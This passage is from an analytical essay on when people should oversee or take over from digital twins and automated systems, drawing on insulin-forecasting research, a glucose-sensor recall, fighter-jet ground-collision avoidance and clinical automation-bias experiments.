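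Consecutive glucose readings are not exchangeable, but whole days may nearly be. The engineer can record the largest d² on each of 99 normal days and use the 95th smallest value as the limit. This limit would falsely flag at most 5% of similar days, however strongly the errors within a day are correlated. The guarantee fails when the patient changes, which is when monitoring the twin matters most. It also holds only on average, so a prediction interval could contain the true reading 99% of the time at night but only 80% after meals.

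Another signal is that current conditions no longer resemble those in which the developers tested the model. Vallée recommends that every medical twin come with a statement of its target population, forecast horizon, supported treatments and known failure conditions. Software could enforce much of this statement, for example by preventing the twin from acting alone when a patient starts taking steroids. Checking the range of each input separately is not enough, because a large meal and a long run may each be familiar while the combination is new. A good recent record is also weak reassurance because, as Chen and colleagues note, operating a twin provides evidence only about the conditions it encounters, which may cover a narrow range.

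### Good forecasts, wrong treatment

A twin can pass all of these tests and still be unfit to choose a treatment. Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, using neural networks for type 1 diabetes. They developed their method on records from 13 patients in a Manchester dataset and kept back records from 12 patients in an American one, OhioT1DM, to confirm the results. For each patient, they trained six kinds of network on the earliest 60% of the record, chose the best version on the next 20% and tested it on the last 20%. They did this from five random starting points, which made 750 networks.

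The researchers then ran two tests. One measured how well each network forecast glucose up to two hours ahead. The other added 2 to 15 units of insulin to the network's input and recorded how the two-hour forecast changed. More insulin should lower the forecast. The table shows three of the six networks and a baseline that repeats the last glucose reading.

| Method | Typical two-hour error, mg/dL (Manchester / Ohio) | Change in forecast per unit of insulin, mg/dL (Manchester / Ohio) |
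|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last reading | 58.9 / 58.4 | none |
| Plain network | 64.2 / 67.9 | −2.0 / −0.5 |
| Guided network, no direction penalty | 66.4 / 73.0 | +0.1 / +1.7 |
| Guided network with direction penalty | 69.3 / 72.5 | −5.2 / −3.4 |

The baseline was the most accurate of these four forecasters, although it cannot represent insulin at all. The network with the strongest response in the right direction was among the least accurate. It was penalized during training whenever extra insulin raised its forecast or extra carbohydrate lowered it. Without that penalty, the forecast rose with more insulin for 11 of the 25 patients, probably because people often take insulin when their glucose is already high or rising, so a network can learn from the records that insulin precedes high glucose. A twin that acted on this pattern would withhold insulin when glucose was high.

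However, the penalised network's advantage over the plain one was statistically clear only in Ohio. The networks tested fed their own five-minute forecasts back in, so the baseline's success may not extend to networks that forecast two hours ahead in one step. Ibrahim and colleagues tested only the direction of the response, and its size also looks doubtful. The Manchester patients' treatment settings were based on a unit of insulin lowering glucose by 32 mg/dL on average, about six times the penalised network's figure. Under those settings, lowering glucose by 80 mg/dL takes 2.5 units, while the network's figure implies about 15. Insulin acts for longer than two hours, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

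None of these networks treated anyone, and better twins are possible. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which individual twins guided fortnightly changes to insulin-pump settings and improved glucose control over six months. But the network study supports Vallée's argument that a twin that compares treatments needs more than accuracy under past treatment. A patient's record covers only the doses the patient took, so it can't show what would have followed a different dose.

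It also suggests how to use disagreement with an independent model as a trigger. Two of the networks in the table had two-hour errors within 3 mg/dL of each other in Manchester, yet only one lowered its forecast in response to insulin. Comparing their routine forecasts might not reveal that difference. Software should run the proposed dose through both models and call a person if only one predicts a safe outcome. Agreement between the models is reassuring only to the extent that they differ in data and assumptions, because two networks trained on the same records can make the same mistake.

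### When the sensor is wrong

In November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a correction covering about 3 million FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors in the United States, about half of which had already expired or been used. Internal tests had found that some sensors gave falsely low readings, and the company traced the fault to one production line. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classified the correction as its most serious type of recall. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide associated with the fault by 7 January 2026, but these reports do not establish that the fault caused each injury or death.

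A falsely low reading can lead a patient to eat sugar they don't need or to skip insulin, and it would lead an automatic pump to cut the dose wrongly. The residual test catches a sensor whose readings suddenly drop by 40 mg/dL, but it may miss one that has read 40 mg/dL too low since the day the patient put it on. A twin that learns from those readings predicts equally low values, so the gap between prediction and measurement stays small.

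The check therefore has to come from outside the loop. Abbott and the FDA told patients to use a blood glucose meter whenever the sensor did not match their symptoms or expectations, but this works only if the patient notices the mismatch. A second sensor could also provide the check. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* gives the example of a patient who wears two sensors, with a flag raised when their readings differ by more than 20 mg/dL. The flag does not show which sensor is wrong, and two sensors from the same faulty production line could be wrong in the same way and raise no flag.

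### Pumps at their limit and hidden decline

Faults also occur in insulin delivery. A pump may report a dose as delivered when the tube under the skin has failed. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* notes that pumps can detect back-pressure in the tube, but many failures do not trigger this alarm. Software can instead look for the effect on glucose. One measure in the infusion-set study compares average glucose over the past hour with the average over the past day, and adds up the difference for as long as the hourly average is higher. A second estimates the insulin in the blood from the recorded doses. If both are high, the insulin is probably not reaching the patient.

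A working device can reach its delivery limit, after which the patient receives the same dose even if the controller calculates a larger one. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends a warning when delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target.

A controller that has not reached its limit can hide the same decline. This is called masking, and it can happen when newborns receive automated oxygen. The device measures the oxygen in the baby's blood and adjusts the oxygen in the air the baby breathes. If an infection begins to impair the baby's breathing, the device supplies more. The blood oxygen might stay at 92% while the oxygen in the air rises from 25% to 40%, so the low-oxygen alarm that would have brought a nurse never sounds.

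The solution is to put an alarm on how much oxygen the controller supplies. *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care* describes a unit that alerts staff when the baseline oxygen supply trends upwards by more than 5%. The article considers masking generally not a problem where staff watch the babies closely. That is reasonable, but one benefit the FDA expects from such devices is a lower staff workload, and a hospital can't rely on close observation while using the device to reduce it. Extra oxygen can also be the wrong treatment. A baby whose breathing keeps pausing may need stimulation or pressure support even though the oxygen reading looks acceptable.

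The same alarm would also work for a drone. If an autopilot flies straight with a damaged wing, the course looks normal, but the autopilot has to keep correcting by larger and larger amounts.

### Actions too grave for a confidence score

Some actions may need a person's approval however confident the twin is. The previous section gave a moral reason for this, but there is also a statistical one. Suppose an error would be so harmful that the intervention threshold is 0.01%. To be 95% sure that the twin's error rate is below that, its developers would need about 30,000 comparable decisions without an error. They will almost never have that many for rare and drastic actions, such as stopping a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure. A stated confidence of 99.99% then comes from the model's assumptions, with little evidence to support it.

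Designers can respond with a list of actions that always require approval, or with hard limits on what the device may deliver. The FDA's examples of limits include the rate of delivery, the total dose over time and a minimum of 21% oxygen in an anaesthetic gas mixture. A limit works at any hour without a reviewer, but it also stops the device from giving more to the rare patient who needs it. Mandatory approval avoids this problem only if a person can answer in the time available, so it would be a bad rule for a defibrillator.

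### Fixed and adaptive conditions

Existing systems can try out an action in the twin before carrying it out, as Chen and colleagues note, but mostly do so under the preset conditions mentioned in the previous section. Fixed conditions are easy to test and explain, but the same forecast error may ruin one decision and not affect another, and the normal size of the errors can change whenever engineers update the model.

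Combining fixed conditions also increases false alarms. If a twin runs eight independent tests, each with a 5% rate of false flags, about a third of its sound decisions will trigger at least one. Chen and colleagues propose gathering evidence from several indirect sources and then choosing a response, such as acting more cautiously, collecting more data, or checking or updating the model. They also propose dividing authority between people and software according to the model's validity, its uncertainty, the safety constraints and the consequences of the action. For example, a twin with a suspect sensor might still make small dose changes, but need approval for a large one and request a finger-prick test in the meantime.

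An adaptive limit that follows recent data may, like an adaptive twin, come to treat a patient's slow decline as normal. Some schemes prevent this by changing the limits only after an operator has confirmed that the new data are normal, but this takes time and assumes that the operator can tell. A compromise would be to let software tighten its own limits immediately but loosen them only with a person's approval.

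The same caution applies to a twin that has repaired itself after being flagged. Chen and colleagues describe a setup with two copies of the model. The live copy keeps making decisions while the software updates the idle one, which takes over only after it has passed tests on new data. They found that most existing systems either stop the machine for retraining or put the updated model straight back in control, on the assumption that it has improved.

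## How much time does a person need to take over?

A sign of trouble helps only if a person can act on it within the time budget, which is the time between the first warning and the point where it is too late to prevent harm. The real times in this section come from aircraft and their automation, not from digital twins.

Suppose a digital twin controls a pump that automatically gives a patient a drug to keep their blood pressure up. The twin warns a nurse that the pressure is heading for a dangerous low.

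| Part of the takeover | Invented time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 5 s | The nurse hears the alarm and turns to the screen |
| Understanding | 20 s | The nurse reads the pressure and the recent doses |
| Deciding | 15 s | The nurse chooses a new dose |
| Acting | 10 s | The nurse enters and confirms it |
| Waiting | 60 s | The drug raises the pressure |

The nurse needs 50 seconds and the drug needs another 60 to work, for a total of 110 seconds. If the alarm sounds 90 seconds before the pressure becomes dangerous, the drug works 20 seconds too late. The drug needs 60 of those 90 seconds, which leaves a time budget of only 30 seconds, and even a nurse who decided instantly would need 35.

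Delays in the system use up some of the person's time before the alarm sounds. The FDA asks manufacturers of closed-loop devices to account for the sensor's response time, the interval between its readings, and communication delays. The twin's calculations also take time, and Chen and colleagues note that the required calculation speed depends on how fast the controlled system changes. If these delays add up to 15 seconds, an alarm meant to give 90 seconds' notice gives 75.

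Takeover times also vary. If they average 110 seconds with a standard deviation of 20 and follow a bell curve, the alarm must give about 143 seconds' notice for 95% of takeovers to finish in time. With 90 seconds' notice, only 16% do. The careful reviewer, who corrects 80% of errors when there is time, would then correct about 13%, which raises the intervention threshold calculated earlier from 3.7% to about 20%.

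### Three ways to gain time

Earlier warnings give a person more time to take over, but forecasts are less certain further ahead. Suppose the twin predicts a blood pressure of 67 mmHg, the danger line is 55, and the alarm sounds whenever the chance of crossing the line exceeds 5%. For a forecast 90 seconds ahead with a standard deviation of 6 mmHg, the chance is about 2%, so the alarm does not sound. If the uncertainty grows with the square root of time, the standard deviation at 160 seconds is 8 mmHg and the chance is about 7%. The alarm now sounds at the same predicted pressure, and the nurse answers more needless calls.

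A machine can instead go to a safe state before it calls anyone. A drone might circle over open ground while its pilot works out what is wrong. If the pump had a back-up dose that kept the pressure above the line for five minutes, a person who needed 110 seconds to take over would have ample time. Finding such a state is difficult. Pausing a painkiller for five minutes may do little harm, but pausing a blood-pressure drug could be fatal. The FDA cautions that safe mitigations differ between patient populations, places of use and clinical routines, so designers need to work out medical fallback modes case by case.

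The nurse can also make the decision in advance, for example by approving a range of doses at the start of the shift. The pump can then adjust the dose within that range without further approval, so the nurse's speed does not matter. But a patient who needs more than the maximum approved dose is probably deteriorating, and then the 110 seconds matter again. Limits set in advance work best with an alarm that sounds well before the pump reaches them.

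### Times from the cockpit

Some warnings come too late to give a crew much chance of recovering. A NASA document on cockpit alerts quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board on Asiana Airlines flight 214, which crashed while landing at San Francisco in 2013. The board found that a low-speed warning would have come only about 11 seconds before impact, and that the crew would have needed additional time to correct the problem. A jet engine at idle takes several seconds to reach full thrust, so the crew would have spent part of those 11 seconds waiting for power.

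Fighter pilots can lose far more time than that. A hard turn drains blood from the pilot's head and may cause the pilot to pass out. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that put the total incapacitation at 28 seconds.

*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for the US Air Force's *Airman* magazine, describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn of more than 8g during a 2016 training flight. The F-16 fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet while the instructor shouted "recover" over the radio. With less than four seconds left, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the jet upright and pulled it into a climb.

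*Automation saves another pilot*, an article from the US aircraft owners' association AOPA, quotes what the student later told NASA engineers about waking up. He thought he was in bed, heard the shouting, saw his legs and the cockpit, and could not make sense of it. He needed perhaps 30 seconds to bring the aircraft under control. He had noticed the warning well before he understood it, and a louder warning would not have shortened that delay.

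An alert pilot is much faster. Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot who helped develop Auto GCAS, told Aviation Today (2018) that extensive testing had put the last point at which an alert pilot could prevent a crash at 1.5 seconds. That figure is for someone already flying the aircraft and watching the ground, while the 28 seconds is for someone who was unconscious. A person supervising a twin is in neither position, so these figures are extremes and do not predict how long a nurse or drone operator would take.

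They also don't show how much an idle supervisor differs from one who is busy elsewhere. The FDA warns that automation can turn a user's role from active to passive, and that a user who interacts less with the patient and device may not fully understand the state of either. In the pump example, a busy nurse at another bed might take 40 seconds to notice the alarm, for a total of 145 seconds. An idle nurse beside the screen might notice in 5 seconds but need 60 to work out what the pump had been doing, for a total of 150 seconds. A pager would help the busy nurse, while the idle one needs a display of recent doses and trends.

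These delays are invented, and a hospital would need its own figures. The FDA recommends that clinical studies collect data on how users respond when faults occur and devices enter fallback modes. If manufacturers timed each part of those responses separately, they could see which part to shorten.

### When nobody answers

A designer also has to choose what happens if the person stays silent. Under a consent rule, which applies whenever a human is in the loop, the system doesn't act until the person approves. Under a veto rule, the system announces an action and carries it out unless someone objects in time.

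Either rule can kill the patient on the pump if the nurse is busy with another patient. Suppose the pressure is falling and the twin correctly proposes a higher dose. Under a consent rule, the pump can't raise the dose until the nurse approves it, and the pressure collapses in the meantime. Now suppose the pressure sensor has slipped to the floor, where it reads too high, and the twin proposes halving the dose. Under a veto rule with a 30-second window, the nurse doesn't object in time, and the pump halves a dose that the patient needs.

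The better rule therefore depends on the action as well as the device. As with a doctor's decision to treat, it comes down to two harms: a, if a wrong action goes ahead, and b, if a right one does not. With p again the chance that the action is wrong, going ahead without an answer is better if

p < b / (a + b).

If wrongly halving the dose does 50 times as much harm as wrongly leaving it unchanged, silence should count as permission only when p is below about 2%. When a patient's pressure is collapsing, failing to raise the dose may do 50 times as much harm as raising it wrongly, and the limit would then be about 98%. A pump could use a veto rule for modest increases and a consent rule for large cuts.

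A veto window also delays every action by its full length unless someone can approve early. Silence is hard to interpret because the nurse may agree, may not have heard, or may have fainted. Requiring a tap on the screen to confirm presence would at least distinguish agreement from absence.

Civil and military aviation handle imminent collisions with the ground differently. In airliners, a ground-proximity system warns the crew, who fly the escape manoeuvre themselves. Boeing told Aviation Today in 2018 that pilots should remain in full control during such manoeuvres. It had found no economic or safety benefit in an automatic version and expected high retraining costs. That argument is reasonable for two trained pilots with time to react, but a warning cannot save a fighter pilot who is unconscious. In air defence, a wrong action can do far more harm, because a veto rule can mean that the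 system fires on an aircraft unless a person stops it.

### The machine that overrides the pilot

Auto GCAS reverses the usual roles. A person flies the aircraft while the software monitors its path, and the designers had to decide when the software should step in. It is safety automation rather than a digital twin in the strict sense, although it forecasts the path of one particular aircraft.

*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of slides by Skoog, the NASA manager of the test project, describes how the automatic recovery works. The software estimates the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now, with a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5g pull and a climb. The estimate accounts for the jet's mass, configuration and available thrust. Meanwhile, the software scans a digital map around the projected path and records the highest terrain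 at each distance. If the predicted recovery would only just clear that terrain, the autopilot carries it out and then returns control to the pilot.

Earlier systems used height above the ground, but a height that is safe in a shallow descent can be fatal in a steep dive. Engineers on the project instead based the timing rule on available reaction time, the number of seconds a pilot can still wait before a recovery would come too late. A reserve of 1.5 seconds equals 300 feet for a jet descending at 200 feet per second and 1,200 feet at 800 feet per second, in addition to the height needed for the pull-up.

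The designers tested pilots to find out how late an automatic recovery had to start to avoid being a nuisance. According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The designers used these flights to derive a "nuisance budget", the time between the point where an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance and the point where the hardest possible recovery would just clear the ground.

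Skoog's plan for the test flights was to simulate every run, start with at least 4 seconds of available reaction time, and work down through 3 and 2 to 1.5 seconds. The sequence stopped as soon as the crew reached its comfort threshold, and a control room could call an abort. The tests therefore measured how late expert pilots were willing to start a recovery they were expecting, not how fast a surprised pilot reacts.

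Pilots accept an automatic recovery if it is both timely and aggressive. Altunkaya and Özkol state this as two conditions:

- The smallest height above the terrain during the recovery equals a preset buffer.
- At least one control stays at its permitted limit until the aircraft reaches its closest point to the ground.

A gentle recovery would have to start earlier, when the pilot could still have managed alone. Altunkaya and Özkol's controller, which meets the conditions without forecasting a whole flight path, avoided the ground in 849 of 850 simulated dives.

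Acting late also makes it easier to tell whether the pilot needs help. Ten seconds before impact, a pilot who has not pulled up may be lining up an attack. At 1.5 seconds, as Flynn explained, the system can safely treat the lack of a response as an emergency. The pilot still has some control, since Shapiro describes a prompt to the pilot before the system acts, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* mentions an override. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display come together as the automatic recovery approaches. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who found the arrowheads helpful, but the researchers warned that pilots might use them to fly closer to the ground than before.

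### Why preventing crashes comes third

The designers ranked their requirements in this order:

1. Do no harm. The system must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of the jet or pilot, or put them in danger.
2. Do not impede. Pilots must be able to fly low, use weapons, manoeuvre in combat and keep close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

A needless pull-up may lead a pilot to switch Auto GCAS off and fly unprotected later, so the harm it does includes the crashes that the system will then fail to prevent. The test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The formula for silence omits this later harm because it treats each decision separately. If a crash is a thousand times worse than a needless pull-up, the formula favours pulling up even when it is 99% likely to be unnecessary. The same problem arises with an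 alarm that a nurse can silence for a whole shift.

This order means that the system will not prevent every crash. Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident in the historical record. Shapiro reports that in the development tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure.

Auto GCAS also has a strong operational record. In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business said that it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Lockheed Martin's page gives the same totals since the system entered service in late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated Air Force Research Laboratory page, gives one fewer of each, probably because it is older. The system has already saved more than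 the 10 lives the Air Force expected it to save over the F-16's remaining service life.

Counting a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. In the 2016 case, the instructor did not know whether the system or the student had recovered the jet until they watched the cockpit recording. The totals also exclude needless pull-ups and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate. But an unconscious pilot four seconds from the ground had no other way to survive, and even a few such cases are good evidence that the machine should have final control in that situation.

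Israel is also buying Auto GCAS for its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that two more types of jet will get it. For light civil aircraft, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports few nuisance activations in 53 test flights, some as low as 500 feet. The flights totaled 61 hours, which is too little to measure how often rare failures occur.

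The last-second rule would be harder to apply to a medical twin. Engineers know how quickly an F-16 can pull up, and the terrain is fixed. Patients respond differently to the same drug, and one patient's response can change within hours, so the point at which treatment comes too late is uncertain. The twin would have to act or call for help earlier, which would cause more false alarms.

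## Do people who step in decide better than the machine?

Calling a person in time helps only if that person decides better than the machine would have. The person can leave a wrong action uncorrected (m in the threshold formula) or spoil a right one (s). Experiments have measured both error rates, and they are often much higher than the 20% and 2% assumed for the careful reviewer. In nearly all of these experiments, software gave advice and a person made the decision. None involved an autonomous digital twin, so the results apply to twins only to the extent that judging a twin's action resembles judging advice.

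### Three ways to miss an error

In the earlier example, a nurse's blood-pressure pump is about to halve a needed dose because a sensor has slipped. A nurse with automation bias sees that the patient is pale and clammy but accepts the lower dose because the twin is usually right. A complacent nurse looks at neither the patient nor the screen because nothing has gone wrong all night. A nurse who has lost situational awareness looks and suspects a fault, but has not followed the case and can't work out what the dose should be.

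These failures need different remedies. A warning that the sensor is unreliable might overcome automation bias, but a complacent nurse won't read it, and a nurse who has lost track of the case still won't know what dose to give.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, notes that automation has led people in aviation and monitoring tasks to miss problems it did not flag and to follow its wrong advice. Missing a problem is probably the greater danger with a human on the loop, because the twin acts without asking. Experiments in which a machine advises a person can't measure this danger well, because they ask the person to consider every decision.

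### People, machines and pairs

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments compared people alone, an AI alone and people helped by an AI. The differences are given as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

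The result depended on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). One team's experiments, which used the same procedure for different tasks, illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% right | 73% right | 69% right |
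| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% right | 73% right | 90% right |

With the birds, the AI alone was wrong 27% of the time and people working with the AI were wrong only 10% of the time, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. With the hotel reviews, people working with the AI made more errors than the AI alone. They must therefore have overruled at least 5% of its right answers, and more if they corrected any of its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

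Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Their October 2026 update covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. The agents may have made mistakes, since the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. But the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement on the main result is good evidence for it. Where people were stronger than the AI, the newer analysis found that the AI's help did not improve their results by a wide margin, which is less encouraging than the earlier finding.

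These results don't show that people should never step in. Most of the experiments resemble the policy of reviewing everything, which also did badly in the earlier example. An intervention threshold sends people only the decisions most likely to be wrong. In the newer analysis, pairs also did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This gives some support for dividing the work, but it is only a correlation.

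### When the advice is wrong

Average scores don't show what happens when the machine is wrong, so some researchers insert errors on purpose. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

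| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied intervention threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 53% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 45% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 30% |

The last column applies the threshold formula, again assuming that an interruption does 1% as much harm as an error. Even the very experienced radiologists failed to correct 54.5% of the wrong suggestions (m) and replaced 17.7% of the right ones with wrong ratings (s). Asking one of them would be worthwhile only if the AI had at least a 30% chance of being wrong, compared with 3.7% for the careful reviewer. The real thresholds are probably lower, because a rating one step off the correct one counts as an error here even if it would not change the patient's care.

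Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

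The trial offered half of the doctors sound recommendations in all six cases and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of them. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better unaided.

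*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) does make that comparison, in an experiment where 259 clinicians from nine US states made treatment decisions about acute respiratory failure. When the AI's predictions were wrong, clinicians were less accurate than they were without AI. They treated more patients unnecessarily and left more patients who needed treatment untreated. Withholding the wrong predictions restored much of the accuracy but made clinicians more likely to undertreat patients, an effect that appeared only among those new to AI. A twin that hands back control without a recommendation might have the same effect if a nurse takes the lack of a recommendation to mean that no action is needed.

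People vary widely in how readily they follow bad advice from AI. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The same paper cites a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied on AI very little. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice.

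Time pressure may affect the size of errors more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off, which corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. These new errors made up about 7% of all assessments with or without time pressure, but the final estimates were further from the truth under pressure. There were too few cases for a firm statistical test. The risk when the AI is wrong is also higher than 7%, because that figure includes all the assessments in which the AI was right.

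### Friend or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Automation failed at this kind of task in the Patriot missile accidents of 2003. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

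People who knew least about AI changed their answer after about 20% of its suggestions. The rate peaked at 25% among people with more knowledge and experience, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence in AI among people who know a little about it. These rates measure how easily people are influenced, but they don't show who decides best, because switching is sometimes right, as when good advice corrects a wrong answer.

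In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the estimated chance of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group. This is encouraging for military training, but training may not explain the difference, because the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point and took part in 2025, three years after the comparison group.

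Kahn and colleagues also looked for the opposite failure, rejecting correct advice. Their example is the crew of the USS Vincennes, who rejected a correct identification of an airliner in 1988. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make needless distrust much more common than automation bias. That figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which people were already right and had nothing to change. The paper says the analysis was limited to trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easier rounds, 44% of them with AI advice, would produce about 519 trials with advice in total, and the analysis includes 516. The same problem would make the 8.3% and 18.2% figures too low, because advice can't lead someone into an error they have already made.

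### Losing the skill to take over

A person who takes over from a twin has to do the job without it, perhaps after months of letting it do most of the work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for loss of skill among doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. After its introduction, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

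Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI to help detect growths, which is consistent with complacency.

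A before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, partly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued that the workload could have tired or hurried the doctors. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

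Another result from the study supports these objections. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had found without it before. If the only problem were weaker unaided skill, the AI should have made up for at least some of it. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower detection rates both with and without AI. However, the drop without AI remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was not statistically clear after adjustment. Doctors at another centre, followed from 2021 to 2023, kept up their detection rate without AI. Loss of skill is therefore a reasonable worry, but this study is weak evidence that it happens within months. In a published reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues call their work hypothesis-generating.

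### Which remedies work?

Some trial evidence supports showing people how uncertain the machine is. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and the advice contained serious errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy score and a traffic light for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

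In the 2024 meta-analysis, by contrast, showing an AI's confidence made no significant difference. The traffic light in the new trial may have helped because it was based on the average rating of three other AI models, so it provided information that ChatGPT's own confidence might not. This is a reason to show a nurse using a twin whether an independent model agrees with the proposed dose. But the trial's overall score combines cases with good advice and cases with bad advice, so it can't show whether the lights also made doctors reject sound recommendations.

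Warning people about an AI's errors may also help. In the randomised experiment *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 175 students classified invented tissue samples with an AI's help, and warnings reduced the bias they picked up from it. Evidence on whether AI explanations help is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one people gained more from AI that gave explanations.

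Another common proposal is to ask for the person's judgement before showing the machine's. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both arrangements improved on conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone. Participants in the aircraft and tumour experiments also answered first, and some still abandoned right answers for wrong ones. The procedure does record what the person thought beforehand, so a hospital can count how often people switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the machine's. But it takes time, so it is a poor fit for a pump that needs an answer within 30 seconds.

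Regular practice without the machine is so far only a recommendation. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off, in a letter responding to the colonoscopy study and sharing its title. They also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. This would reveal a loss of skill before an AI breakdown did. Patients examined with the AI off might lose its benefit, which is a reason to use simulation.

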